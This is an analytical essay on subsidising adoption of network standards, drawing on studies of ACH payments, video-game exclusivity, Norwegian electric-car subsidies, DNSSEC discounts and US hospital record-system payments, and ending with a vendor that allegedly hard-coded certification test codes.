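American banks use the automated clearing house (ACH) to make electronic payments such as wages and bills. Both the sender's bank and the recipient's bank have to use it, so each bank that joins makes ACH more useful to the others.

Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2002), in *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, use the small branches of large banks as a source of one-sided variation. When a large bank adopts ACH, its branch in a small town gets it too, for reasons that probably have little to do with the town. If competing local banks then adopt ACH, the branch is a more likely cause than local conditions. Gowrisankaran and Stavins also test whether adoption clusters geographically and whether banks with larger competitors adopt more often, and they conclude that network effects are moderately large.

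Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (2006), in *Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry*, extended this approach to a structural model in which both banks and their customers choose whether to adopt. They used adoption decisions by banks based outside the local network as an instrument. They estimated the model by indirect inference, adjusting it until simulated data had the same statistical patterns as the real data.

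"Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry" (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, 2006) found that the main obstacle to adopting automated clearinghouse (ACH) payments was the large fixed cost to customers of starting to use them. It nevertheless recommends moderate subsidies to customers and larger ones to banks. One possible reason is that a bank's decision affects all its customers, while a customer's decision affects only the people who exchange payments with that customer. The largest subsidy should therefore not always go to the group with the highest costs.

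The gain from correcting the network effect may be modest. An earlier version of the paper (2003) estimates that the best number of ACH transactions was about 16 percent above the number the market produced. That version used a different estimation method but also found customers' fixed costs to be the main obstacle.

An earlier version of the branch study is harder to reconcile with this. In it, Gowrisankaran and Stavins concluded that the sunk costs of adoption appeared to be low and that much of the network effect came from information problems. Both findings could be right if the sunk costs they measured were the banks' own. Whether costs or information problems hold back adoption matters to a sponsor, because telling banks who else has joined is usually much cheaper than paying them.

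The Federal Reserve's changes to its fees for processing ACH payments also give some evidence on discounts. *The Effect of Pricing on Demand and Revenue* reports that fee changes affected sending somewhat more than receiving. A cut also had a larger effect on credits, where the payer sends the money, than on debits, where the recipient collects it. This was probably because many customers disliked automatic deductions and few companies offered them. A fee cut was unlikely to generate enough new business to pay for itself.

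### Exclusive video games

In *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets* (2013), Robin Lee estimated who gained from exclusive games in the American video game market between 2000 and 2005. Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale about a year before Microsoft's Xbox and Nintendo's GameCube, so it already had an installed base when they launched.

Lee modelled which consoles and games households bought, and which consoles game publishers supported. Both groups could look ahead in the model, since households buy a console partly for its future games and publishers care how many households will later own it. Lee then simulated a market in which console makers could not own games or sign exclusive contracts for them.

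In that simulation, console sales were 7 percent higher, game sales were 58 percent higher and consumers were $1.5 billion better off, mainly because more games were available on more consoles. Sony was the only console maker to gain. Exclusivity had therefore helped the two newcomers, probably because it gave households a reason to buy a console other than the market leader's.

This is the opposite of the result in Doganoglu and Wright's model, where exclusive contracts protect the firm that arrives first. It also means exclusivity can help a newcomer while leaving consumers worse off. The loss to consumers would be smaller than $1.5 billion, or might even be a gain, if without exclusivity Microsoft would not have entered or console makers would have financed fewer new games.

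### Electric cars in Norway

Norway subsidised both electric cars and charging stations. Electric cars were exempt from the 25 percent value-added tax and from a registration tax, which for the average petrol or diesel car was about half the manufacturer's suggested price. National and county governments also offered one-off grants for public chargers. Electric cars' share of new car sales rose from almost zero in 2010 to more than 20 percent in 2015.

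*Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets* (Springel, 2020) compares the two subsidies using records of every new car registered in those years. In the model, households choose among cars of all fuel types, and firms install chargers if there are enough electric cars nearby to cover the cost.

The charger grants serve as the instrument for chargers, because they varied between counties and years and gave car buyers no money directly. They would be a poor instrument if officials had offered grants where they expected electric car sales to rise. Springel argues that this is unlikely, because most grants came from plans made years earlier, and finds that next year's grants do not predict this year's sales.

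For cars, the instrument is the density of petrol stations. Where fewer stations compete, petrol tends to cost more, and drivers save more by going electric. This instrument is more questionable, because chargers may also be expensive to run in counties with few petrol stations. Springel gets similar results using electric cars' local access to bus lanes as the instrument instead.

The two subsidies together added about 23,000 electric cars between 2010 and 2015, an increase of 63 percent. This implies that about 61 percent of the electric cars sold would have been bought without the subsidies. The other 39 percent is the additionality, the share of paid-for adoption that would not have happened without the payment. Additionality may be even lower in the United States, where research that Springel cites found that 70 percent of federal tax credits for electric cars went to households that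 would have bought one anyway.

Every 100 million kroner ($12.4 million) spent on charger grants led to 1,423 additional electric cars, compared with 502 for the same amount spent on tax exemptions for buyers. Each additional car therefore cost the government about 70,000 kroner ($8,700) through the grants and 199,000 kroner ($24,700) through the exemptions.

These averages come from programmes of very different sizes. The exemptions alone added 20,193 cars and the grants alone 1,786, which implies spending of about 4 billion kroner on buyers and 125 million on chargers. The grants may look better partly because Norway had funded only the most useful chargers.

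Springel therefore also simulated spending equal amounts on either chargers or buyers, starting from no subsidies. Chargers are the better use of a small budget, but their advantage shrinks as spending grows, and eventually buyers are. Splitting the budget between the two can do better than spending it all on one. The Norwegian figures suggest the same, since the two subsidies together added about 1,000 more cars than they would have added separately.

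In Springel's estimates, a rise in the price of the Nissan Leaf reduced sales of other electric models, because fewer Leafs on the road meant fewer chargers. Without this network effect, a rise in one model's price would normally help its competitors. The drop in sales was largest when the charging network was small. A firm that sells products for a new standard may therefore benefit from a subsidy to its competitor.

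An American study by Li and colleagues (2017) is also evidence for subsidising chargers over car purchases. According to Springel, they found that electric car sales would have doubled if the $924 million of tax incentives for car buyers had been spent on charging stations instead.

### Where the estimates agree and where they depend on assumptions

The studies of cinemas, bank payments and electric cars all give reasons to treat the two sides of a market differently, but only Springel compares equal spending on each side. Caoui would start with film suppliers, and Springel with charging suppliers unless the budget is large, while Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran would subsidise both banks and customers, with larger subsidies for banks. These are different kinds of participant, but in each case a single decision on the favoured side reaches many people. A digital film can play in every equipped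 cinema, a charger serves many drivers and a bank has many customers. This is broadly what the theory of which side to subsidise predicts, but three industries are too few to establish a rule.

Two of the studies also find that a subsidy can be too large, though they use different measures. Springel counts additional cars and finds that a large charger subsidy adds fewer than the alternative. Caoui looks at profit after costs. In Caoui's simulations, a 75 percent subsidy produces the fastest adoption of any cinema subsidy but the lowest profit, so a sponsor that judged its programme by the number of adopters would rate the least profitable subsidy as the most successful.

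Springel's result depends partly on the model's assumption that buyers value the logarithm of the number of chargers. Going from 10 chargers to 20 then matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the model assumes diminishing returns. Springel checks this assumption against the data, and it is reasonable, but the exact budget at which subsidizing buyers becomes the better choice depends on it. That budget is probably also well above the 125 million kroner that Norway spent on chargers, so there is little direct evidence to test it.

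The models also make opposite assumptions about foresight. Springel assumes that car buyers consider only the chargers that exist when they buy, while Caoui assumes that cinemas correctly predict how many films will be available digitally in every future period. Springel's estimates barely change in a version where buyers look ahead, but there is no such test for a subsidy that also changes what people expect.

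The cinemas in Caoui's simulations correctly foresee the switch to digital, so they don't fear adopting alone. The subsidies therefore correct mainly for the benefits to others that each cinema ignores. When a standard is being launched, a subsidy that also reassured nervous cinemas could achieve more than the simulations suggest.

All of these industries also had a standard that caught on. Cinemas had good reason to go digital because it saved them money, and they would have done so without a further subsidy. Researchers have detailed records because thousands of firms or households eventually adopted these standards, and a standard that nobody adopts leaves almost no data. The estimates are therefore better evidence on how far a payment can speed up adoption than on whether it can save a standard that would otherwise fail.

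## Discounts for securing internet domain names

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) are a standard for protecting internet addresses. Unlike digital projection, DNSSEC brought its adopters little direct benefit. Two decades after its introduction in 1997, only about 1 percent of .com names used it. In the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, about half of all names or more used it, and the organisation that runs each country's national domain had offered a small discount for doing so.

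### Why hardly anyone signed

When someone types a bank's web address, a computer called a resolver, usually run by the user's internet provider, looks up the matching numerical address. An attacker who gets a false answer into the resolver's memory can send the bank's customers to a copy of the bank's site. With DNSSEC, each answer carries a digital signature, which the resolver checks against a key that the name's operator publishes. An attacker could publish a key too, so the organisation one level up has to confirm the real one by listing its fingerprint. For a name ending in .nl, that organisation is the Dutch registry. If the fingerprint is missing, the resolver cannot check the signature.

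DNSSEC protects users only when a domain name is signed and their resolver checks the signature, so neither step achieves much until the other is common. Arends and Jantzen write in *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC* that the standard also has a reputation for causing outages, because a signing mistake can make a website unreachable. Ulrich Wisser of the Swedish registry said in an interview for CENTR, the association of European registries, that customers don't ask for DNSSEC and that the companies selling names have low margins (*DNSSEC deployment and automation*, 2021).

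### What the registries offered

Registries sell names through registrars, companies that deal with the public and often run the servers that answer queries about their customers' names. A registrar pays the registry a yearly fee for each name, so the registry can reward signing by charging less for signed names.

The Dutch registry, SIDN, took €0.28 a year off the fee for each domain name correctly signed with DNSSEC, and the Swedish registry took off 10 kronor (about $1.10), according to *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues. The Dutch discount was about 8 percent of the fee, according to Toet's 2012 SIDN presentation, *DNSSEC for .nl*. Norway's registry, Norid, gave 10 percent off for names that stayed signed for a whole year.

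SIDN's scheme began on 1 July 2012, according to Toet, and SIDN's annual report for 2012 confirms the year. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* gives 2015 instead, but that is probably the start date of the Registrar Scorecard, a wider programme of payments for security standards that began that year, according to SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard has a positive impact on all fronts*.

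Norid introduced DNSSEC at the end of 2014, offered the discount for two years and paid a last bonus in December 2017. The Swedish discount was still running in March 2021, at 5 percent, or about €0.60 a name. SIDN has reduced its payment, which Henneke (2019) puts at €0.20 in *DNSSEC for .nl*. Since the second half of 2023, registrars have had to support DNSSEC to qualify for SIDN's payments for other standards, according to SIDN's *Algorithms based on outdated SHA-1 cryptography to be removed from DNSSEC protocol*. It is unclear whether SIDN still pays separately for signing.

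The table shows the share of names with DNSSEC. The 2016 figures come from Chung and colleagues, the 2018 figures from *DNSSEC Operational Practices* by van Rijswijk-Deij, Le and colleagues, and the later figures from SIDN and CENTR.

| Zone | End of 2016 | November 2018 | Latest dated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (Netherlands) | 51.6% | 53% | 55.9% (January 2021) |
| .se (Sweden) | 46.7% | 54% | about 50% (March 2021) |
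| .no (Norway) | – | 58% | – |
| .is (Iceland) | – | 3% | – |
| .dk (Denmark) | – | 2% | – |
| .fi (Finland) | – | 1% | – |
| .com | 0.7% | 0.7% | – |

The counts are not exactly comparable. Chung and colleagues include every name with a published key, while SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017) reports a Dutch share of only 46 percent.

The top three zones are far ahead of the rest on any count. If the Dutch share would otherwise have been 3 percent, like Iceland's, about 94 percent of the signed Dutch names in 2018 were additional, compared with 39 percent of the electric cars in Springel's study. At €0.20 each, discounts on the 3.2 million Dutch names signed by 2019 would cost only €640,000 a year, about 3 percent of SIDN's turnover.

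### Paying the companies that decide for everyone

A discount of €0.28 would not persuade the owner of one name to learn about cryptography. But many owners leave technical matters to a registrar, and a registrar with an automatic signing system can apply it to every name it runs. Suppose such a system costs €50,000 a year. At €0.28 a name, a registrar with 400,000 signed names receives €112,000 and makes a profit, while one with 5,000 receives €1,400, far less than the system costs. SIDN could therefore offer all of its roughly 1,800 registrars the same rate and still spend most of the money on the few with the most names.

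SIDN had originally planned to teach registrars about DNSSEC and to sign at most 10,000 high-profile names. Early in 2011 it concluded that lack of knowledge was fairly easy to fix and that the initial investment was the bigger obstacle. The Swedish registry was also reporting good results from its discount. Toet writes that SIDN set its own discount high enough to cover a registrar's investment, but too low for registrars to cut their customers' prices by much.

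SIDN thought five to ten large registrars would be enough. Its staff contacted each of them about 25 times a year and used the rivalry between them. SIDN's forecast peaked at 937,000 signed names, but the actual number had reached 1.29 million by autumn 2012. In Henneke's list of the ten registrars with the most signed names, the top three account for 81 percent of the ten's total. By December 2014, more than 36 percent of Dutch names were signed (Internet Society 2014). Growth then slowed because every registrar with a very large portfolio had joined by early 2017. Norway's signed names were even more concentrated, with ten registrars accounting for 98.4 percent in September 2018.

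*Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment* (Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) compares the large operators that together run 80 percent of each zone's names with the small operators that run the rest. In July 2017 the large operators had signed 63 percent of their names in both the Dutch and Swedish zones. The small operators had signed 9 percent of theirs in the Dutch zone and 5 percent in the Swedish zone. In .com, where nobody offered a discount, both groups had signed less than 1 percent. This is what one would expect if a payment per name is worthwhile only for operators with many names.

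It also mattered that registrars could sign names without waiting for customers to ask. Norid changed its contract to make clear that registrars did not need each customer's consent to sign their names. Elsewhere, Chung and colleagues found that the registrar OVH, which offered free signing but only on request, had signed 26 percent of its names by the end of 2016. GoDaddy, which charged $35 a year, had signed 0.02 percent of its names.

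Paying registrars had much less effect on organisations that manage their own names. SIDN's 2017 survey found that only 4 out of 64 banks had signed their domain names, although banks are a favourite target for fake websites. Among small retailers, many of which leave signing to a registrar, the share was 29 percent. The share among government bodies rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 52 percent in 2017, but SIDN credits that mainly to an official list of standards that public bodies must either use or explain not using, and to a public website that tests whether the standards are in use.

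### How much was due to the money?

The registries that paid for signing also promoted it in other ways. Norid ran a free two-day training course for registrars and added DNSSEC to the software it gives them. The Dutch and Czech registries supported the development of widely used programs. According to CENTR's *More than one million .nl domain names secured with DNSSEC*, SIDN first let registrars automate signing on 15 May 2012, only six weeks before the discount began. The Dutch government added DNSSEC to its list of standards that June. Any of these could have contributed to the surge that summer. Toet says a discount works only if the registry puts a lot of effort into helping registrars.

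Registrars that sell names in several zones provide better evidence, because their staff have the same training whichever name they handle. Loopia in Sweden and KPN in the Netherlands added signatures to their customers' .com names, but by default sent the fingerprint to the registry only for names in their home zones, where names with both earned a discount. At the end of 2016, only one of Loopia's 131,726 signed names in .com, .net and .org had a fingerprint at the registry, according to the IETF's *Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment*.

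Chung and colleagues bought a .com name from each company and found that both companies could send the fingerprint when a customer asked, so money is a likely reason for the difference. But both companies sold .com names through a partner, and handling every fingerprint through that partner may have meant extra work.

Other registrars signed names properly in zones where they received no discount. PCExtreme, a Dutch company, raised the signed share of its .com, .net and .org names from 0.44 percent to 98.3 percent within ten days in March 2015. SIDN's Marco Davids says that signing in .com and the European Union's .eu zone rose when TransIP, another Dutch registrar, adopted DNSSEC to earn the Dutch discount. Le and colleagues traced more than 34 percent of the signed names in .com, .net and .org to operators that also managed many signed names in the two discount zones. About half of those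 names lacked the fingerprint, so the spillover was smaller than that figure implies. It was too small to invalidate the comparison between zones, since signed names remained at about 1 percent of .com, .net and .org.

### The side that nobody paid

SIDN paid only for signing, so it had to hope that internet providers would start checking signatures once enough names were signed. They were slow to do so. In February 2017, when nearly half of Dutch names were signed, neither of the two biggest providers, KPN and Ziggo, checked signatures for its customers. By the time the signed share had reached 54 percent, 22 percent of Dutch users had their lookups checked, still below the European average of 25 percent, according to SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE*.

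Henneke explains that the providers feared calls from customers who could not reach a website, often outsourced their equipment, and were "too big to care" about SIDN's incentives. The two largest also waited for each other. A few cents per name was a useful sum to a registrar, but SIDN had nothing comparable to offer a telephone company.

KPN eventually began checking DNSSEC signatures for all its broadband and mobile customers, who made up 30 to 40 percent of Dutch internet users. Domain signing may have made that decision easier, but the decision took years. In Sweden, all the major providers supported DNSSEC by 2021. Besides offering the discount, the Swedish registry ran a community in which providers and registrars helped one another with technical problems.

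### What the discount bought

SIDN Labs (2016), the Dutch registry's research team, called the discount very successful but warned that "Money might outweigh quality". Le and colleagues tested this using daily measurements of every name in the Dutch and Swedish zones. The Dutch data covered 5.4 million names from February 2016 to July 2017, and the Swedish data covered 1.4 million names starting in June 2016.

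They judged the signatures by guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A signed name usually has a working key that signs the address records and a main key that vouches for the working key. Under the guidelines, operators should use a strong signing method and long enough keys, and replace the working key regularly. The table shows the share of names that met each guideline, based on results that van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues reproduce in their slides.

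| Guideline | .nl, large operators | .nl, small operators | .se, large operators | .se, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing method | 76.6% | 87.4% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Length of main key | 97.6% | 99.2% | 83.7% | 96.3% |
| Replacement of working key | 8.2% | 39.4% | 6.2% | 43.0% |

Nearly all working keys were long enough, but the most common length, 1,024 bits, is acceptable only if the operator replaces the key every 90 days. More than 90 percent of the domain names that failed the replacement requirement had kept the same working key throughout the study. Almost every large operator failed to replace keys often enough. By contrast, TransIP was the only large Dutch operator that used weak signing methods.

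Le and colleagues suggest that large operators avoided replacing keys because doing so is complicated and risky, and because the discount did not require it. That is plausible, but they compared large operators with small ones, not paid operators with unpaid ones. An operator with 300,000 names might be wary of replacing keys even without a discount, because one error could take many websites offline. The minority of small operators that signed did so for little financial gain, so they were probably unusually keen, and most of their names failed the test as well. The study shows that the discount did not ensure good practice, but it does not show that the discount made practice worse, and a name signed with an old key is still harder to forge than an unsigned one.

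The discount worked better for the requirements that the registries checked. They tested every signed name daily for correct keys, signatures and fingerprints, and a registrar with too many failures could lose future discounts. Antagonist, a Dutch registrar, had complete signatures on 95 percent of its .nl names but 53 percent of its names in .com, .net and .org. The figures for Binero in Sweden were 93 and 38 percent. A sponsor that pays by the unit, whether for signed names or for AI safety test reports, should therefore expect recipients to meet the conditions it checks and put less effort into the rest.

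### Tighter conditions

SIDN initially attached very few conditions to the discount because it wanted large registrars to join quickly. By 2019 it was deducting money for signing errors. It later restricted payment to names with secure, modern signing methods, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. In July 2017, 23 percent of large operators' signed Dutch names used methods outside the guidelines. On a page written after mid-2023, SIDN says about 0.08 percent of all signed names still use the outdated methods. The payment rule probably helped, but the internet's technical standards also began to discourage those methods in 2019, and researchers demonstrated a serious attack on the underlying technique in 2020.

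The larger failing was in replacing keys, which SIDN's descriptions of the new rules do not mention. Its preferred signing method reduces the problem, though, because the NIST guidelines allow operators to keep that method's keys for two years instead of 90 days. More than 40 percent of signed Dutch names still used an older approved method, and SIDN has said it may stop counting those names too.

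Registrars now have to sign at least 20 percent of their names to qualify for SIDN's other payments. Realtime Register's *SIDN Incentives*, an undated help page for registrars, gives 10 percent. That was probably an earlier threshold, since SIDN reviews the figure every year to consider raising it. More than half of the names in the zone are signed, so the 20 percent threshold affects only registrars that have signed very few of theirs.

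The stricter terms have not visibly reduced signing. The signed share of Dutch names rose from 54.8 to 55.9 percent during 2020, when SIDN was already tightening its criteria and cutting the payment. The number of signed names also appears to have grown, from 3.4 million in January 2021 to roughly 4 million, the total implied by SIDN's statement that the 3,200 names with outdated methods are about 0.08 percent of signed names. In Norway the signed share stayed about the same after the discount ended. Registrars had already paid for their signing systems, and leaving them on costs little, particularly for registrars that never replace their keys.

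Norid now relies on its authority over registrars instead of payment. In August 2025 it told them they must correct any names still registered with outdated signing methods (Norid, 2025).

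## US payments to hospitals for certified record systems

The United States government paid millions of dollars per hospital to spread electronic medical records. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which Congress passed in February 2009 as part of its economic stimulus, rewarded hospitals and doctors for using record systems that an approved testing body had certified. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) reports that 98 percent of eligible hospitals took part over the life of the programme and received $21.8 billion, while 60 percent of eligible office-based providers received $16.2 billion.

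A record system is useful to a hospital on its own, and more useful if other hospitals can read the records it sends. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) gives a different reason why hospitals might buy too few systems. Much of the saving from better care goes to insurers, and no single insurer gains enough to pay for a hospital's system. The HITECH money came through two public insurers, Medicare (which mainly covers older people) and Medicaid (which covers people on low incomes). The sponsor therefore stood to gain from adoption even though it sold no record systems. Dranove and colleagues also point out that hospitals may have held back simply because they doubted the systems were worth the price.

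### What earned a payment

The developer of a record system had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and pass tests by an independent certifying body. The hospital then had to show "meaningful use" of the system, for example by entering medication orders by computer for more than 30 percent of patients taking medication. The requirements grew over three stages, as *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes. A hospital could qualify more easily by adopting, implementing or upgrading a system, according to *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*.

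For a hospital that discharged between 1,150 and 23,000 patients a year, Medicare's first payment was

$$s\,(\$1{,}770{,}000 + \$200\,d)$$

where $d$ is the number of discharges and $s$ is, roughly, Medicare's share of the days patients spent in the hospital. Medicaid paid by the same formula, using its own share, if its patients made up at least 10 percent of the total. Take a hospital with 7,000 discharges, a Medicare share of 55 percent and a Medicaid share of 17 percent, which is close to the average for independent hospitals. It would get about $2.3 million in the first year. The payment then fell by a quarter of its original size each year, so four years brought in about $5.7 million. Dranove and colleagues put the cost of installing and running an advanced system at $10 million or more.

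From October 2014, Medicare also penalised hospitals that did not meet the criteria. It withheld a quarter of the annual increase in its payment rates at first, and this share later rose to three quarters.

Hospitals that already had a system before 2009 could claim the same money as new adopters.

### Two estimates of what the money achieved

Dranove and colleagues studied 854 independent hospitals from 2006 to 2011. They counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions: computerised ordering of drugs and tests, or computerised doctors' notes. The payment formula gave some hospitals much more than others relative to their operating costs, and the researchers found that adoption sped up more after 2008 among the hospitals with more to gain. The average hospital's payment raised its chance of adopting in a given year by about 70 percent, from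 a base of 9.6 percent. Adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011, and the researchers' model predicts that it would have reached 67 percent without the payments.

The additionality follows directly. Of the 77 adopters in every 100 hospitals, 67 would have adopted anyway and 10 would not, so 13 percent of the adoption that the government paid for was additional. The average payment to an adopter was $6.2 million. The government had to pay 7.7 adopters to gain one more, so each additional adoption cost

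$$\$6.2\text{ million} \times \frac{0.77}{0.10} \approx \$48\text{ million}$$

Most of the waste came from paying hospitals that already had a system. Only 29 of the 77 adopted after 2008, and 10 of those 29 were additional, or 34 percent, close to the 39 percent for electric cars in Norway. Paying only the newcomers, at the same average rate, would have cost about $18 million per additional adoption. Dranove and colleagues think this was politically impractical because it would have seemed unfair to hospitals that had invested early. The government also wanted existing users to meet the meaningful use criteria.

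These figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in the annual chance of adoption runs from 22 to 127 percent. By a rough calculation, that range implies between 4 and 13 additional adopters per 100 hospitals, and a cost of between about $35 million and well over $100 million for each additional adopter.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) reached a much more favourable verdict. They compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 that could not claim, before the payments began (2008 to 2010) and afterwards (2011 to 2015). Adoption among eligible hospitals had been rising by 3.2 percentage points a year and then rose by 14.2. Among ineligible hospitals the annual gain went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

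$$(14.2 - 3.2) - (3.3 - 0.1) = 7.8$$

They report 7.9 percentage points, presumably because they rounded at the end. On this estimate, a little over half of each year's gain was additional. Over five years, that adds up to about 40 additional adopters per 100 hospitals, starting from adoption of 15 percent in 2010. Healthcare Innovation quotes their figure of $20.9 billion paid to hospitals through 2015. That is about $12 million per additional adopter.

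| | Dranove and colleagues | Adler-Milstein and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 854 independent, all eligible | 4,268 eligible, 851 ineligible |
| Years | 2006–2011 | 2008–2015 |
| Comparison | Larger with smaller expected payments | Eligible with ineligible hospitals |
| Additional adopters per 100 hospitals | 10 by 2011 | About 40 by 2015 |
| Additional share of all adopters | 13% | About 46% |
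| Cost per additional adopter | $48 million | About $12 million |

The last three figures for Adler-Milstein and Jha are simple arithmetic from their results, and they did not publish them.

### Why the verdicts differ

Both calculations put spending at just under $5 million per eligible hospital, including hospitals that did not adopt. The fourfold gap in cost per additional adopter therefore comes almost entirely from their different counts of additional adopters.

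Timing explains part of the gap. Dranove and colleagues compare several years of payments with adoptions only up to 2011, the year the payments began, so their count leaves out any hospital that the programme brought in later. But they also estimate that adoption would have reached 77 percent by 2013 without the programme, so some of the hospitals they count as additional adopted only about two years early.

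Their method also leaves out any effect that was the same for every hospital. If the law convinced all hospital managers that paper records would soon be obsolete, hospitals due large and small payments would have sped up adoption equally, and the model would count the whole increase as adoption that would have happened anyway. The programme also set up regional centres to help with adoption, and the estimate could miss their effect for the same reason.

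Adler-Milstein and Jha capture these wider effects, but they rely on ineligible hospitals to show what eligible ones would have done without the programme. The ineligible hospitals were psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. According to *Hospitals Ineligible for Federal Meaningful Use Have Low Rates of EHR Adoption* in Becker's Hospital Review, between 2 and 6 percent of them had an electronic system when 12 percent of short-term hospitals did. Adoption of a new technology usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so a group that starts further behind might have gained fewer percentage points a year even without the payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledge that the groups differ, but say they had no better comparison because the programme was national.

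Walker, Mora and colleagues (2016), in *Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives*, compared the same kinds of hospital from 2009 to 2013 and found similar growth rates in both groups, even though the gap between them widened. Both results can hold if growth was proportionally similar. For example, rises from 3 to 9 percent and from 12 to 36 percent are both a tripling, but the first adds 6 percentage points and the second adds 24. Whether the programme appears to have worked therefore depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or proportions, and neither is clearly the right way to project what would have happened without it.

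The definition of "adoption" also matters. Everson and colleagues show that if a "basic" system must have all ten functions on a list, 9 percent of hospitals had one in 2008, while 73 percent said they had at least partly installed one. The most common number of functions was eight. Under the strict definition, a hospital that went from eight functions to ten counts as a new adopter, just like one that abandoned paper files. Adler-Milstein and Jha's starting point of 15 percent suggests they used a similarly strict definition. It leaves much more room for measured gains than Dranove and colleagues' 48 percent. The definition is probably not the whole explanation, since Dranove and colleagues found a similar effect on the annual chance of adoption when they required both advanced functions.

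The samples also differ. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein said that the programme had "really moved the needle" at for-profit hospitals. Only 8 percent of the hospitals in the other study were for-profit, and that study excluded hospitals that belonged to larger groups.

Dranove and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it uses similar hospitals, but it probably understates the whole programme's effect. Adler-Milstein and Jha's figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Both papers treat the payments largely as a way to speed up adoption that was already coming. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that the incentives worked because many hospitals already planned to adopt the systems and gave it higher priority.

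Even when a payment persuades a hospital to buy a record system, some of the money may benefit the seller. Seven developers had 75 percent of the market, and Dranove and colleagues warn that these developers could have captured part of the subsidy by raising prices, though the study did not test this.

### Why the records did not travel

By 2015, 96 percent of general hospitals had a certified system, according to a federal survey that Healthcare Dive cites. Yet only 20 to 30 percent of health care providers could share electronic records with outside providers, according to a newspaper estimate that California Healthline's *ONC Slams ‘Information Blocking’ Efforts by EHR Vendors, Providers* repeats. The *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office in charge of the certification programme,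 says that more than six in ten hospitals had exchanged some patient information with providers outside their organisation. That is a much lower bar than being able to share records generally.

The payments gave hospitals a reason to own and use a system, but much less reason to connect it to anyone else's. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* criticises the programme for rewarding required processes, such as collecting data and counting messages, instead of results that depend on sharing records. Developers also had a reason to keep their systems incompatible, because a hospital that can easily export its records can easily change developer. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, and the government had just paid to enlarge the developers' networks.

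In 2015 ONC reported complaints that some developers and providers were deliberately obstructing the exchange of records, which it called information blocking. Most complaints concerned developers. Many alleged that developers charged fees that made it too expensive for most customers to send, receive or export records, according to the American Hospital Association (2015). Others said developers forced customers onto proprietary platforms or made it prohibitively costly to change systems. ONC had little doubt that blocking was happening, but it admitted that formal research was limited and anecdotes were hard to interpret. Some failures to share were unintended technical problems, and privacy law required others.

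By then the programme had paid out more than $28 billion, and ONC had no good way to punish a developer. It could withdraw a product's certification, but hospitals that used the product would then fail the meaningful use criteria or have to buy a new system. In Health Data Management's *Info Blocking Gains Prominence as Interoperability Challenge*, an ONC official called this a blunt instrument that would hurt innocent providers. A sponsor that ties its payments to a certificate can therefore find it hard to withdraw the certificate once many people rely on it.

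ONC found that existing law did not cover many kinds of blocking and asked Congress to act. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned the practice, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers and exchange networks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Information Blocking*. ONC's detailed rules took effect in April 2021. Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over* reports no enforcement since 2021, although people had submitted nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026. That month the government announced its first notices to developers whose products might be breaking the rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA reaches 500M health records exchanged*.

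Sharing has still improved. TechTarget's *Health information orgs blame developers for blocking data-sharing* reports that, in federal surveys of the organisations that pass records between providers, the share reporting possible blocking fell from 91 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2025. The share that complained about developers' fees fell from 81 to 59 percent. These figures reflect the perceptions of organisations with an interest in easier sharing. The declines also came before any penalties, so the threat of penalties may have caused them, or the ban may have had little to do with them.

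The government's voluntary national exchange network had exchanged about 10 million records by January 2025 and more than 1 billion by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny Of Health Information Sharing* and Becker's Hospital Review. It reached that total seventeen years after Congress passed the law that was meant to get records shared.

### Passing the test without the software

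In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American developers of record systems, and several of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle a government lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, the claims were only allegations and there was no finding of liability.

To win certification, a system had to handle standardised drug codes, which let one computer recognise a prescription written on another. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into its software, instead of enabling it to look up any code in a complete database. The software passed, and the certifying body did not know that the program could not handle the codes for other drugs.

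The government also alleged that the software did not keep an accurate log of what users did, sometimes failed to check for dangerous combinations of drugs, did not reliably record orders for scans, and did not meet the rules on transferring records to another developer's system. Doctors who used the software had claimed federal incentive payments on the basis of its certification, so the government argued that eClinicalWorks had caused them to submit false claims. It separately alleged that the company paid some customers kickbacks for promoting its product.

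Sixteen codes would have been a reasonable sample if the company had not known which codes would be tested. A program that handles 90 percent of all codes has only a $0.9^{16}$, or 19 percent, chance of getting 16 randomly chosen ones right. A program that contains only 16 of the many thousands of codes has almost no chance. When the developer knows the codes in advance, both programs can pass, so a pass no longer distinguishes them from a program that works.

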